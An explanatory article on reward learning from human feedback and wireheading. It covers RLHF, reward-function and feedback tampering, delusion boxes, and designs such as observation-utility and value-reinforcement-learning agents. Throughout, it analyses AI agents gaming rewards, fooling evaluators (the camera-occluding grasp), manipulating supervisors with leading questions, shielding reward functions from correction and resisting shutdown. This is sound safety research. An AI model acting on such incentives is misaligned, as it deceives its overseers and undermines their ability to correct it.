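# Learning norms from human feedback without wireheading

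## What does it mean to learn norms from human feedback?

Learning norms from human feedback is a way of training an AI system to behave well when nobody can write down in full what good behaviour is. People rate the system's actions, compare its answers, correct it or give it rules, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system accordingly. A norm here is a standard of correct behaviour that people recognise and can partly state, although no rule, text or single judgement fully defines it. The danger is that the system may learn to get good ratings rather than to behave well, because people sometimes give good ratings to things they would reject if they saw them clearly. In the extreme case, which researchers call wireheading, the system gains reward by controlling the process that produces it, without achieving what its designers wanted.

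### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The technical vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program acts step by step and receives a numerical score, the reward, for its actions. The policy is the rule by which the program picks an action, given what it observes. Training changes the policy to increase total reward. A value function estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation, so that training can credit an action whose reward comes late. "Value" here refers to predicted reward, not to human values.

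A video game has a score that can serve as a reward, but housework has no such score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a formula over sensor readings, and a formula that only roughly captures the task often produces behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what people wanted. The researchers instead learned the reward from human feedback. Contractors watched pairs of clips from a simulated robot or an Atari game, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts the score people would give, and at the same time trained the policy to maximise those predictions. DeepMind (2017), one of the two laboratories involved, reported that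 a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from around 900 pieces of feedback.

Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about people. The model gives each option a score r, and the chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If two options have equal scores, a rater has a 50 per cent chance of preferring either one. A gap of one point gives the higher-scoring option a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of two gives it 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues compare the result to Elo ratings in chess. They also allowed a 10 per cent chance that a rater answers at random, because people still make mistakes when one option is far better.

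In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied a three-step version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and named the result InstructGPT.

1. Contractors, about 40 of them, wrote good answers to prompts. The researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce answers of this kind, on a set of about 13,000 prompts.
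2. For another 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. A reward model learned to predict the winner of each pair, using the formula above.
3. The policy answered 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the policy towards answers that scored higher.

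The third step does not maximise the bare score. For a prompt x and an answer y, the policy receives

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives that answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the model from step one, and β sets how much the difference counts. The second term penalises drift away from the step-one model. Ouyang and colleagues put it there because a policy that optimises hard against a learned score will come upon answers that the score overrates.

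The contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT to those of plain GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time, and they preferred even those of a version with a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. They agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons. Reward models predicted the choices of the contractors who had trained them with 72 per cent accuracy, and those of contractors whose choices were not in the training data with about 70 per cent. So the reward in step three predicts what one small group of people would pick, about as accurately as one member's choices predict another's. Ouyang and colleagues describe their procedure as aligning GPT-3 with the stated preferences of their contractors and researchers, and do not claim that it aligns the model with human values more broadly. The blog post *When Your AIs Deceive You* notes that variants of RLHF have since been used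 in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

### Imitation, fixed rewards and value learning

RLHF combines several distinct ideas. The first is imitation, in which the system copies what people do. A pure imitator also copies people's mistakes, and it can't learn tasks that people can't demonstrate. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot with many joints and a very non-human body, which a person could hardly steer but could easily judge.

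In the Atari game, the system maximises a fixed reward. The designers write the formula for the score beforehand, and the system gets the highest score it can. If the formula is wrong, nothing the system later observes counts as a reason to change it.

Value learning means inferring from evidence what people want and acting on the inference. Nobody specifies the target in advance, and each new rating can revise the estimate. Step two of RLHF looks like value learning. Step three is less clear-cut, because it trains the policy on the estimate as if it were a fixed reward, and the drift penalty guards only crudely against errors in the estimate. It therefore matters in practice how often the designers collect new feedback. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons while the policy changed, and found that this kept it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Ouyang and colleagues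 could also repeat steps two and three, though most of their comparisons came from models that had been through only step one.

### Why norms and not preferences

Researchers who use RLHF usually describe their target as human preferences, where a preference is an ordering of two options. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues call this a thin concept because it records that someone puts A above B but leaves out the reasons. It also doesn't specify whether the person likes A more, tends to choose it, or judges it better all things considered. Without the reasons, they argue, a system has little basis for evaluating options that nobody has ranked.

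*The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. Its examples range from keeping promises to how close one may stand to somebody in conversation. These rules can be effective without being written down, and children learn much of what they need to know about them without anyone deliberately teaching them.

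Zhi-Xuan and colleagues then conclude that the usual description of RLHF raters is wrong. A contractor who compares two answers is judging how good each one is of its kind, by answering a question such as "how well does this follow the instructions?", rather than reporting which one she would like to have. Her choice is evidence about a standard, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, and the system ought to learn that standard. They offer a hypothetical case in which what people would like differs from what they think a model should do. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories, but the same users may well answer differently if asked whether a model ought to do so, all legal and moral considerations included.

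Whether the target is people's preferences or a norm matters for wireheading. If preferences are the target, a system that changes what people prefer succeeds as fully as one that satisfies the preferences they already had. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that alignment that only satisfies expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that gets compliance by shaping what they come to want. If a norm is the target, a system that distorts a rater's opinion only makes that rater's feedback less reliable evidence of the norm.

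A community's norms can be unfair, and somebody has to decide which of them a system should follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have all the affected parties negotiate this, which would be hard to do in practice. People also use the same word for different standards. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed open-ended answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, but some of those people wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the model to voice unpopular views. The two human coders agreed only moderately, so the 49 per cent figure is uncertain, but the disagreement about what truthfulness means is visible in the answers themselves.

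Much of the alignment literature passes over these questions. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, while 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in. Both figures call for some caution. Pairs of annotators agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined values, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.22. They agreed more often when distinguishing preferences from principles (86 per cent, kappa 0.47). The sample also consists of papers that cite at least one of four well-known works, including the two RLHF papers described above, which partly explains the heavy reliance on preferences. Still, the 79 per cent figure would have to be far off for papers that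 neither define nor describe values to be a minority.

### Learning a language

Alignment researcher Abram Demski uses language learning to show what kind of target a norm is. There are clearly right and wrong ways to use English, but there is no gold standard for correct usage, meaning a measure accurate enough to treat as the truth when judging everything else.

A large body of text can't serve as the standard for correct usage, because people make mistakes when they write. A learner has to tell typos from correct usage, and a language model that only imitates text will learn to produce the typos too. Explicit rules are also inadequate. Native speakers follow a grammar that they can't state and that linguists are still trying to uncover. The rules people do know have exceptions, and children are mostly fluent before they hear of them. Human judgement comes closer, because people recognise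 correct usage better than they produce it, which is why they can catch and repair their own mistakes. But judgements are sometimes mistaken too, and Demski does not define correctness as whatever people judge correct.

Yet almost everyone learns to speak. People even have a fair idea of what it means to speak better than their teachers, which is to make fewer of the mistakes that the teachers themselves would call mistakes on a second look.

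One reader objected that the difficulty might come mostly from language change, and that the official French academy could perhaps write a fairly complete set of rules if French stopped changing. Demski replied that freezing English today wouldn't solve the problem, because speakers still couldn't state all the rules, would get some of the stated ones wrong, and would have opinions about what counts as good reasoning about rules. That seems right for English. It is less clear how far it applies to other norms, because a learner of English gets an enormous number of examples, most of them correct, and has little to gain by corrupting them. Demski thinks that imitating people might take a learner 99 per cent of the way, and he leaves open whether that is safe enough. His own requirements for a learner of norms go further and include learning how to interpret feedback.

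### The cleaning robot

Suppose a cleaning robot works for a supervisor who looks at the floor after each round and presses a button if satisfied. Each press gives the robot one unit of reward. For some months the robot cleans properly, the supervisor sees a clean floor, and the button goes down. At least three readings of what the robot should bring about fit this record:

- the floor should be clean;
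- the supervisor should believe that the floor is clean;
- the button should go down.

The first fits the intended interpretation, in which feedback is fallible evidence about what people want. The other two fit the feedback interpretation, in which "good" means whatever the feedback process will score highly. Every rating so far supports all three, because their implications differ only in kinds of situations that haven't been rated.

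| What the robot does | Floor clean? | Supervisor believes it? | Button goes down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the floor before the inspection | yes | yes | yes |
| Pushes the dirt under the rug | no | yes | yes |
| Presses the button itself | no | no | yes |
| Cleans behind a cupboard where nobody looks | yes | no | no |

The third row shows the simplest form of wireheading. A robot could also leave the button alone and rewrite the program that turns a press into a number, so that its reward is always at the maximum. Changing the code or device that computes reward is called reward-function tampering.

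Feedback tampering targets the people or data from which the reward is learned. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a blog post about the 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, describes an example from an experiment in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it fooled the human evaluators by placing its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. The robot didn't need to intend any deception, because training reinforced whatever looked like a grasp from one camera angle.

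Reward hacking is broader than wireheading. It covers any way of scoring well through a flaw in the reward, whether or not the system interferes with the measuring process. For example, a robot rewarded for each gram of dust it collects can empty its bin and sweep up the same dust again. The flaw is in what the designers chose to reward, since the scale is accurate and nobody has been deceived.

A rater can honestly misread what a user wants, without the model exploiting anything. The contractors who trained InstructGPT judged answers to prompts that other people had written, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that what a contractor took a user to mean could differ from what the user meant. A model trained on such judgements learns the contractor's mistake. Clearer instructions, or a chance to ask the user, would fix much of this, because the raters are trying to get it right and their ratings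 still reflect what they think. The supervisor with the dirty rug is in a worse position, because the robot has already corrupted the ratings that ought to correct it.

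## Why would a learner interfere with its own reward?

A cleaning robot would have a reason to press its own reward button if it chose actions by predicting how much reward each would bring. Daniel Dewey made this argument in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He defined a reinforcement learner as an agent that ranks possible futures only by the reward they contain, so a clean floor matters to it only if it leads to reward. People can make cleaning the best way to get reward, and a robot of modest ability will then clean. A more capable robot may find an easier way to get reward, and nothing in the definition gives it a reason to keep cleaning.

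Dewey's argument concerns agents that plan in this way. Whether ordinary training produces such agents is a separate and disputed question, because rewards can shape a system's behaviour without becoming its goal.

Suppose a device in the room computes a robot's reward. If the robot cleans the floor, the device will register 10. If the robot rewrites the device's program, the device will register 1,000, although the floor stays dirty. A robot that maximises predicted reward will therefore rewrite the program. It will do so even if the attempt has only a 2 per cent chance of success and earns nothing if it fails, because the expected reward is 20, twice that of cleaning. Cleaning has the higher expected reward only when the chance of success is below 1 per cent, as it is when the robot cannot reach the device.

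*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks (2025)* points out that an agent tampering with its reward, and expecting to keep collecting it, also has a reason to stop people from switching it off or undoing the tampering. Before tampering, it might pursue ordinary reward only to avoid suspicion.

Designers could try to guard the device. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) imagine putting an intelligent reward box inside the agent. The box works out what rewards people would want to give and punishes any attempt to modify it. An agent that understands this still has a motive to take control of the box, because whoever controls the box also controls the punishments. Stronger guards work only until the agent is clever enough to get past them.

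### Judging futures by the present function

Dewey's remedy changes what the planner adds up. A utility function gives a score to a possible future. An observation-utility agent predicts what would happen under each plan and scores the prediction with the utility function it has now. It does not try to maximise the number that this function, or whatever has replaced it, will later put out. For the robot, the two plans look like this:

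| Plan | Score by the current function | Reading at the device |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | 10 | 10 |
| Rewrite the device | 0 | 1,000 |

The reward maximiser goes by the device reading and rewrites. The observation-utility agent goes by its current function and cleans. Both can predict perfectly well that a rewritten device would show 1,000, but for the observation-utility agent this is just a fact about a device in a room with a dirty floor. In symbols, the reward maximiser picks the plan with the highest

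Σ P(future | plan) × (reward received in that future)

and the observation-utility agent picks the plan with the highest

Σ P(future | plan) × U_now(future)

where the sum runs over all the futures that might follow. Demski and Garrabrant remark on how differently this behaves from a guard. One can try many ways of stopping an advanced reward maximiser from wireheading, and the agent works against each of them, but after the change of design the motive is gone. They suggest, tentatively, an analogy with the distinction between using a word and mentioning it. The observation-utility agent uses its function to judge the world, whereas the reward maximiser treats the function as one more object in the world, whose output it can push up.

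*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents (2016)* calls an agent "hedonistic" if it judges a future by the utility function it will have then. People often judge by their current values instead. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) explains that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because addiction would stop him from valuing his health and his wife, and he judges that prospect by what he cares about today.

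### Current reward function optimisation

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use causal influence diagrams to show what the same remedy depends on. In these diagrams, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to increase, and circles for other relevant variables. Solid arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has an instrumental goal to change something if it can do so and the change would raise its reward. This requires a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions, through the thing it would change, to a reward, so a diagram with no such path rules the goal out. Finding a path shows only that the goal is possible.

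In the diagram of an ordinary reward maximiser, one path leads from the action to the state of the world and on to the reward, as the designers intended. Another leads from the action to the reward function that will be in force at the next step, and from there to the reward. Rewriting the device takes this second route. Current reward function optimisation, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite themselves, removes it. Let S_t be the state of the world at step t and Θ_t the reward function in force at that step. At step k, an ordinary reward maximiser plans to increase

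R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m)

and the redesigned agent plans to increase

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ_k)

The later functions no longer appear in the sum, so no arrow runs from them to the reward.

An agent can still have an indirect reason to influence its reward function. If tomorrow's function differs from today's, the agent will act differently tomorrow, and the result may score badly by today's function. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to keep its function as it is. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that ignores this effect and plans as though it will always follow today's function.

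They compare the designs in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1.

| Agent | What it does about the reward function | What it gathers |
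|---|---|---|
| Maximises observed reward | Sets the reward for both objects to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses the current function and plans for later changes to it | Avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks |
| Uses the current function and ignores later changes to it | Neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles | Diamonds |

The rock gatherer is not trying to inflate its score, but it does the wrong job indefinitely because it shields a mistaken reward function from the person who would have corrected it. Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering too. They don't call either version of the redesigned agent better in general, because the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it. For norms that nobody can state fully at the outset, letting the user change the function seems much more important, because its first version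 will almost certainly be wrong.

Their results need assumptions, each of which amounts to a missing arrow:

- The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- Reward depends on the state of the world at a given time, and not on which reward function is in force at that time.
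- The reward function carries no information about how the world will develop. Only the agent that plans for later changes needs this one. Without it, the agent might alter its function to learn something from the user's reaction.

Everitt and colleagues accept that these conditions often won't fully hold. The redesign also leaves open how to specify a good reward function.

### Falsified observations

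An agent can feed its function false information without changing the function itself. If the cleaning robot's function scores camera images, the robot could earn full marks by taping a photograph of a clean floor over the lens. Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes a system that has learned from examples to recognise successful bridge-building. The system could play a video of bridge-building in front of its camera, and an observation-utility agent has as much incentive to do this as a reward maximiser. Designers could add examples of such tricks to the training data, labelled as failures, but they would have to think of every trick in advance.

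Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, call any mechanism of this sort a delusion box. It sits between the world and the agent, and turns each incoming observation into whatever the agent specifies. They ask when a reward maximiser would use it. Let p be the agent's probability that it has such a box, let 1 be the highest possible reward per step, and let r be the average reward for honest work. Using the box is worth at least p, because if the box exists the agent can set its reward to 1 for good. Honest work is worth at most

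p·r + (1 − p)·1

where the last term generously assumes full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If honest work brings an average of 0.5, that happens at a probability of two thirds, and if it brings 0.9, at about 91 per cent. Exploration can make the agent almost certain that the box exists, so better pay for honest work only delays the switch.

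Ring and Orseau argue that the delusion box would also be used by an agent that seeks a goal defined over its observations and by one that tries to predict its observations correctly, since the latter can feed itself a predictable sequence. An agent that seeks knowledge is the exception, because it gains most from observations it couldn't have predicted and would learn little from a box it had programmed itself. Ring and Orseau acknowledge that these are informal arguments more than proofs. They also consider agents whose code the environment can alter. Under simplified conditions, a reward maximiser with a delusion box then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to preserve its own code, because the box supplies full reward for as long as the agent survives to operate it.

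*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) addresses the delusion box problem by computing utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of the world from its history of actions and observations. It then scores the state of the world according to that model, so it treats a faked image as fake.

One of his examples works roughly like a hidden switch that keeps its setting for four time steps and then takes a random one. The agent scores 1 each time its previous action matched the switch, and it can override its sensor to see whatever it likes. If the score depended on the sensor reading, the agent could override the sensor and match it every time. But during training the agent learns that the reading goes back to its earlier value when an override ends, so something outside the sensor must be storing that value. The agent's utility refers to this outside thing. If the agent leaves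 the sensor alone, it predicts the switch correctly on three of every four steps and guesses on the fourth, for an average of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it keeps the sensor overridden, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it has a reason to leave the sensor alone.

The reason comes from the agent's need for fresh information. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, once the agent had an accurate model, its utility function would place no extra value on continued observation. He offers two examples and no general proof that agents of this type avoid self-delusion. (He does prove, under some assumptions, that an agent which changes itself only for a strict improvement won't alter its utility function.)

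Designers must also specify which parts of the agent's model matter before the agent has learned that model. Hibbard imagines a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent has to find something in its model that corresponds to "John Smith" and to "healthy", and it may find nothing. Everitt and colleagues add that the way a model encodes beliefs can change. One model might record 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor might record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still read the numbers the old way would then favour the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed.

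Hibbard answers the worry that the model may be inaccurate by saying that an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. That is a fair answer for gross errors, but it is less reassuring if the model is accurate nearly everywhere and wrong about the one thing the utility function refers to, because an agent with such a model could be very competent.

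### The easy problem and the hard problem

Observation-utility agents solve what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading, in which the designers already have a function to put inside the agent. In the hard problem, the standard lies in people and nobody can write it down as a function, so the designers have to direct the agent towards it indirectly, with a description such as "do what the supervisor wants". Someone then has to define what it means for the supervisor to want something, and *Stable Pointers to Value II* warns that the agent can usually manipulate whatever the definition refers to.

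Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. Suppose the cleaning robot's current function is the share of the supervisor's wishes that the world satisfies at the end of the day. The supervisor has ten wishes, and an honest day's work satisfies seven of them, for a score of 0.7. Under the drug she has one wish, which is easy to satisfy, so the score is 1. The robot, an observation-utility agent, evaluates both plans with its current function, as it should, and chooses the drug. It can do this without altering the function or falsifying an observation, because the function depends on the supervisor's wishes, which are part of the world the robot can act on.

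One might tie the function to the wishes she has today. The robot would still have to find out what they are, and she might have good reasons to change her mind tomorrow. Dewey does allow for an agent that is unsure of its utility function. The agent holds a pool of candidate functions and scores a history h of actions and observations by

Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

where the sum runs over the candidates U, and P(U | h) is the probability, given the history, that U is the right one. But the history includes the agent's own actions. The robot might ask a leading question, get an answer that favours the least demanding candidate, and then satisfy that. If its rule for P(U | h) recognises a coaxed answer as poor evidence, it gains nothing by the trick, but people have to supply the rule.

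*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies when agents that learn their values have this kind of incentive, and constructs an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats reward as evidence about a hidden utility function. It likewise distinguishes between falsifying observations to satisfy a given function and shifting the evidence towards functions that are easier to satisfy.

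Everitt has mapped his terms to Demski's. Reward-function tampering corresponds to Demski's easy problem, feedback tampering to the hard problem, and current reward function optimisation to the observation-utility agent. The 2021 version of the paper by Everitt and colleagues instead counts feedback tampering as a form of reward-function tampering, because both end in a corrupted function. The earlier mapping is more useful here because it separates a problem that a design change fixes from one that remains after the change. Everitt did not think the delusion box fitted either class. Demski would also divide it into an easy version, which scoring a model of the world solves, and a hard version, which remains because no agent has a perfect model.

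Demski also considers approval-directed agents, which choose each action by how much a person would approve of it and don't plan ahead to maximize approval. The person's judgement serves the same role as the built-in function in an observation-utility agent, so the design is meant to turn the hard problem into the easy one. But the agent still relies on a learned model of the person's judgement, which may be wrong, and it may lose out to agents that plan ahead.

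### When the agent can't compute its own function

Even with a fully specified function that captures every detail of a person's preferences, an agent might still have to estimate what that person would conclude, because human judgement may be too difficult to compute. Philosophers and mathematicians call this logical uncertainty, meaning that the agent has the facts it needs but can't work out what follows from them.

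Demski's example is an AI whose utility function is whatever an idealised human society would decide is best after deliberating under the best conditions. The AI can't simulate this society, so it reasons about what the society would probably decide. Suppose the imagined society builds a simulation of the real world to understand it before deciding. Suppose also that the simulation contains an exact copy of the AI, which could break out and take control of the society's decisions.

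The copy runs the same program on the same information, so it does whatever the AI does. If the AI decides to take control, the copy does too, and it dictates the society's verdict. The AI would then score highest if the copy dictated the verdict that is easiest to satisfy. Evaluating the plan with the current function no longer protects against this, because the function's output depends partly on what the AI decides.

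The designers could stipulate that the imagined society builds no simulations, but Demski preferred that an AI's safety not depend on assumptions about what people do. He suggested that the AI should ignore how its choices affect its estimate of its own utility function, and act as if it could affect only the real world. This resembles Armstrong's indifference and also causal decision theory, which tells an agent to consider what its action causes and ignore what the action merely correlates with, such as the choice of a distant copy of itself. Demski thought this picture was too neat and probably wrong somewhere, and he knew of no design change that would solve the hard problem the way the observation-utility agent solves the easy one.

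## Can reward be treated as evidence without an incentive to corrupt it?

If a robot treats presses of the supervisor's button as evidence of what she wants, it should gain nothing by pressing the button itself, because a press that the robot caused carries no news about her wishes. Several researchers have tried to turn this thought into a design, starting from Dewey's agent with its pool of candidate utility functions. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, writes the value of an action a as

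V(a) = Σ_w P(w | e, a) × Σ_u P(u is correct | w) × u(w)

where e is the evidence so far, w runs over the worlds that might follow from the action, and u runs over the candidates.

The inner sum uses the probabilities that hold in world w after the agent has received that world's feedback. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post about Dewey's design, shows why with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but doesn't know whether the customer is at home or at work. The drone can find out for a small penalty. Its present utility function is evenly split between the two destinations, so finding out looks like a waste. Finding out makes sense only if the drone judges the plan by the utility function it will have once it knows where the customer is.

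Judging by a future function also gives the agent an incentive to influence which function that will be. Suppose the supervisor wants either a deep clean or tidying, and the cleaning robot considers the two equally likely. If she wants a deep clean, the best deep clean scores 4 and tidying scores 1. If she wants tidying, the best tidying scores 10. The robot can ask a neutral question or a leading one to which she always answers "tidying".

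| Plan | Value by the robot's count | Value by what she wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Ask neutrally, then do as she answers | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 | 7 |
| Ask the leading question, then tidy | 10 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 |

The second row shows the robot's count if it takes her answer at face value. If it discounted coaxed answers, it would count 5.5 for the second plan and ask neutrally. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests a quick check for such designs, which is to ask whether the agent would expect to gain by pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains. The robot that takes answers at face value would expect to gain.

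### Motivated value selection

In what Armstrong calls motivated value selection, an agent's current values lead it to manipulate the process that will set its later values. An agent that learns from people's answers could do this without seizing the communication channel. For example, it could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, or word a question ambiguously.

He separates two mistakes with a thought experiment named after an Eddie Izzard sketch, "Cake or Death". An agent gives even odds to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which function is correct before it acts. In the naive version, the agent uses its current, evenly split values to judge what it will do after the answer. Asking then has a value of 0.25 × (1 + 3) = 1. Causing three deaths without asking has a value of 0.5 × 3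 = 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. The formula above fixes this by scoring each outcome with the utility function that is correct in that case, which raises the value of asking to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

The repair does not fix the second mistake. Even when the agent has already worked out that the answer will be "cake", it prefers not to ask, because asking leads to one cake and a value of 1, while not asking still gives 1.5.

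A well-behaved reasoner about facts can't do this. If it knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince it of something, it should already be convinced today. Armstrong demands the same of values and calls the condition conservation of expected ethics: for every candidate u and every action a,

E[ P(u is correct) after a ] = P(u is correct) now.

The neutral question satisfies the condition because it moves the probability of tidying to 1 half the time and to 0 the other half, for an average of 0.5. The leading question fails because it moves the probability to 1 every time.

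This isn't enough, because some statements mix values with facts. Suppose the agent can make either three of one item or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is easier to make. Its expected utility is 1.5. If a reliable source is about to announce that the correct value is the item that's harder to make, the agent will expect only 1, so it has a reason to avoid the announcement. Yet the announcement leaves cake and death equally likely to be the correct value. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold conditional on every fact as well. He didn't know how to build such an agent in general, and he acknowledged that the requirement might be too strong to be useful.

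His "indifferent" agent gets round the problem by compensation. When it changes from utility function u to v, its new score becomes

v − E(v | the change goes through) + E(u | the change fails)

where some chance event blocks the change with a tiny probability, so that the last term has a meaning. If the cleaning robot expects 10 from tidying and would expect 4 from a deep clean after the change, it gets 4 − 4 + 10 = 10 in expectation. It has no reason to resist the change or to bring it about. It also has no interest in finding out what she wants, and it would give up anything it will value after the change for a tiny gain before it. Armstrong accepts both as consequences of indifference.

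### Value reinforcement learning

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, turns conservation of expected ethics into a test that an agent could run on its own beliefs. In the paper's simple setting, the agent takes one action and receives one reward. The action leads to a state s, which includes the condition of the agent's sensor. A person with the true utility function rewards the state according to that function, and a delusion function, which is part of the state, converts this reward into the reading r that the agent sees. If the sensor works properly, r equals the reward the person gave, but if the sensor is jammed at 10, r is 10 whatever the person gave.

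The agent has two sets of beliefs:

- B is its forecast of events. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will then read r.
- C covers values. C(u) is the prior probability that u is the true utility function. This gives a second prediction of the reading: if the sensor is honest, r equals the true utility of s, so C(r | s) is the combined prior probability of all the functions that give s the score r.

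After a reading, the agent updates C by Bayes' rule as though the sensor were honest. The value of an action is

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s)

summed over states, readings and utility functions.

Without a further constraint, an agent that treats reward as evidence behaves exactly like one that maximises reward, because it can choose which evidence it gets. Once the agent has seen r in state s, the only functions still possible are those with u(s) = r, so the sum over u equals r and V(a) is just expected reward. In the paper's chess example, the agent gives a probability of 2/3 to a function that scores a loss at −1 and 1/3 to one that scores a loss at +1, while both score an undecided board at 0. The unconstrained agent loses on purpose and jams its sensor at 1. That reading eliminates the first function, so the loss now counts as a success.

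The remedy is to allow an action only if the two predictions agree, meaning that B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reading r and every state s the action might lead to. Suppose the robot tidies and then jams its sensor at 10. B assigns probability 1 to a reading of 10, but C assigns it one half, so the rule forbids the action. If the robot tidies and leaves the sensor alone, B and C both assign one half to a reading of 10 and one half to a reading of 1, so the rule permits the action.

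The main theorem states that, for permitted actions,

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s).

The reading drops out because, by Bayes' rule, C(u | s, r) equals C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s). Multiplying by B(r | s), which equals C(r | s), cancels the denominator, and summing over all readings leaves C(u). The expected posterior is the prior, so no permitted action shifts the agent's beliefs about values in a direction it can foresee. The chess agent now values a loss at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3 and prefers the undecided board. It can still learn from the reading it gets. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk, where deciding to look inside shouldn't tell you whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should.

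A seemingly simpler agent, one that maximises the right-hand side directly, would never learn if its prior were fixed. If the prior changed at each step, the agent's goal would change too, and the agent would have a reason to stop the learning, like the rock gatherer that avoids its user.

What makes the constraint attractive is that the designers don't have to list the forms of tampering or find the sensor's condition somewhere in an opaque neural network. They need three assumptions:

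- B and C agree in every state where the sensor is honest.
- At least one action passes the test.
- The sensor stays honest unless the agent deliberately alters it.

The result relies heavily on the last of these assumptions, because the theorem removes only the motive for tampering. Some tampering passes the test. If tidying is as likely to deserve a 10 as a 1, a sensor that swaps the two numbers leaves both predictions unchanged, but the robot would learn the opposite of what she wanted. The robot gains nothing by the swap in the one-step setting, so the third assumption excludes it.

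To meet the first assumption, Everitt and Hutter propose starting from a few states where the designers are sure the sensor is accurate. Each of these states gives linear equations linking the forecast of readings to the unknown prior. Their toy model had 20 states (five situations, each with four sensor conditions), seven possible rewards and ten utility functions. Two well-chosen states with accurate sensors were enough to recover the prior. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor showed the maximum reward. Under most settings of the model, the constrained agent could choose only states where the sensor was accurate.

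The theorem covers a single action and a single reward, but the robot's best plan, to ask and then clean, takes two steps. Everitt and Hutter leave longer interactions as an open question. They also warn that the candidate utility functions may include some that assign high utility to tampering, such as one that scores a state by whatever the sensor reads. That function is the feedback interpretation written as a utility function, and every reading fits it perfectly, even when the sensor is jammed. Everitt and Hutter hope that such functions will start with too little prior weight to matter.

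### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn their reward function over many steps while acting on it. They define a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to the candidate reward functions after each complete history of actions and observations. They then examine how much the agent's policy can affect the outcome.

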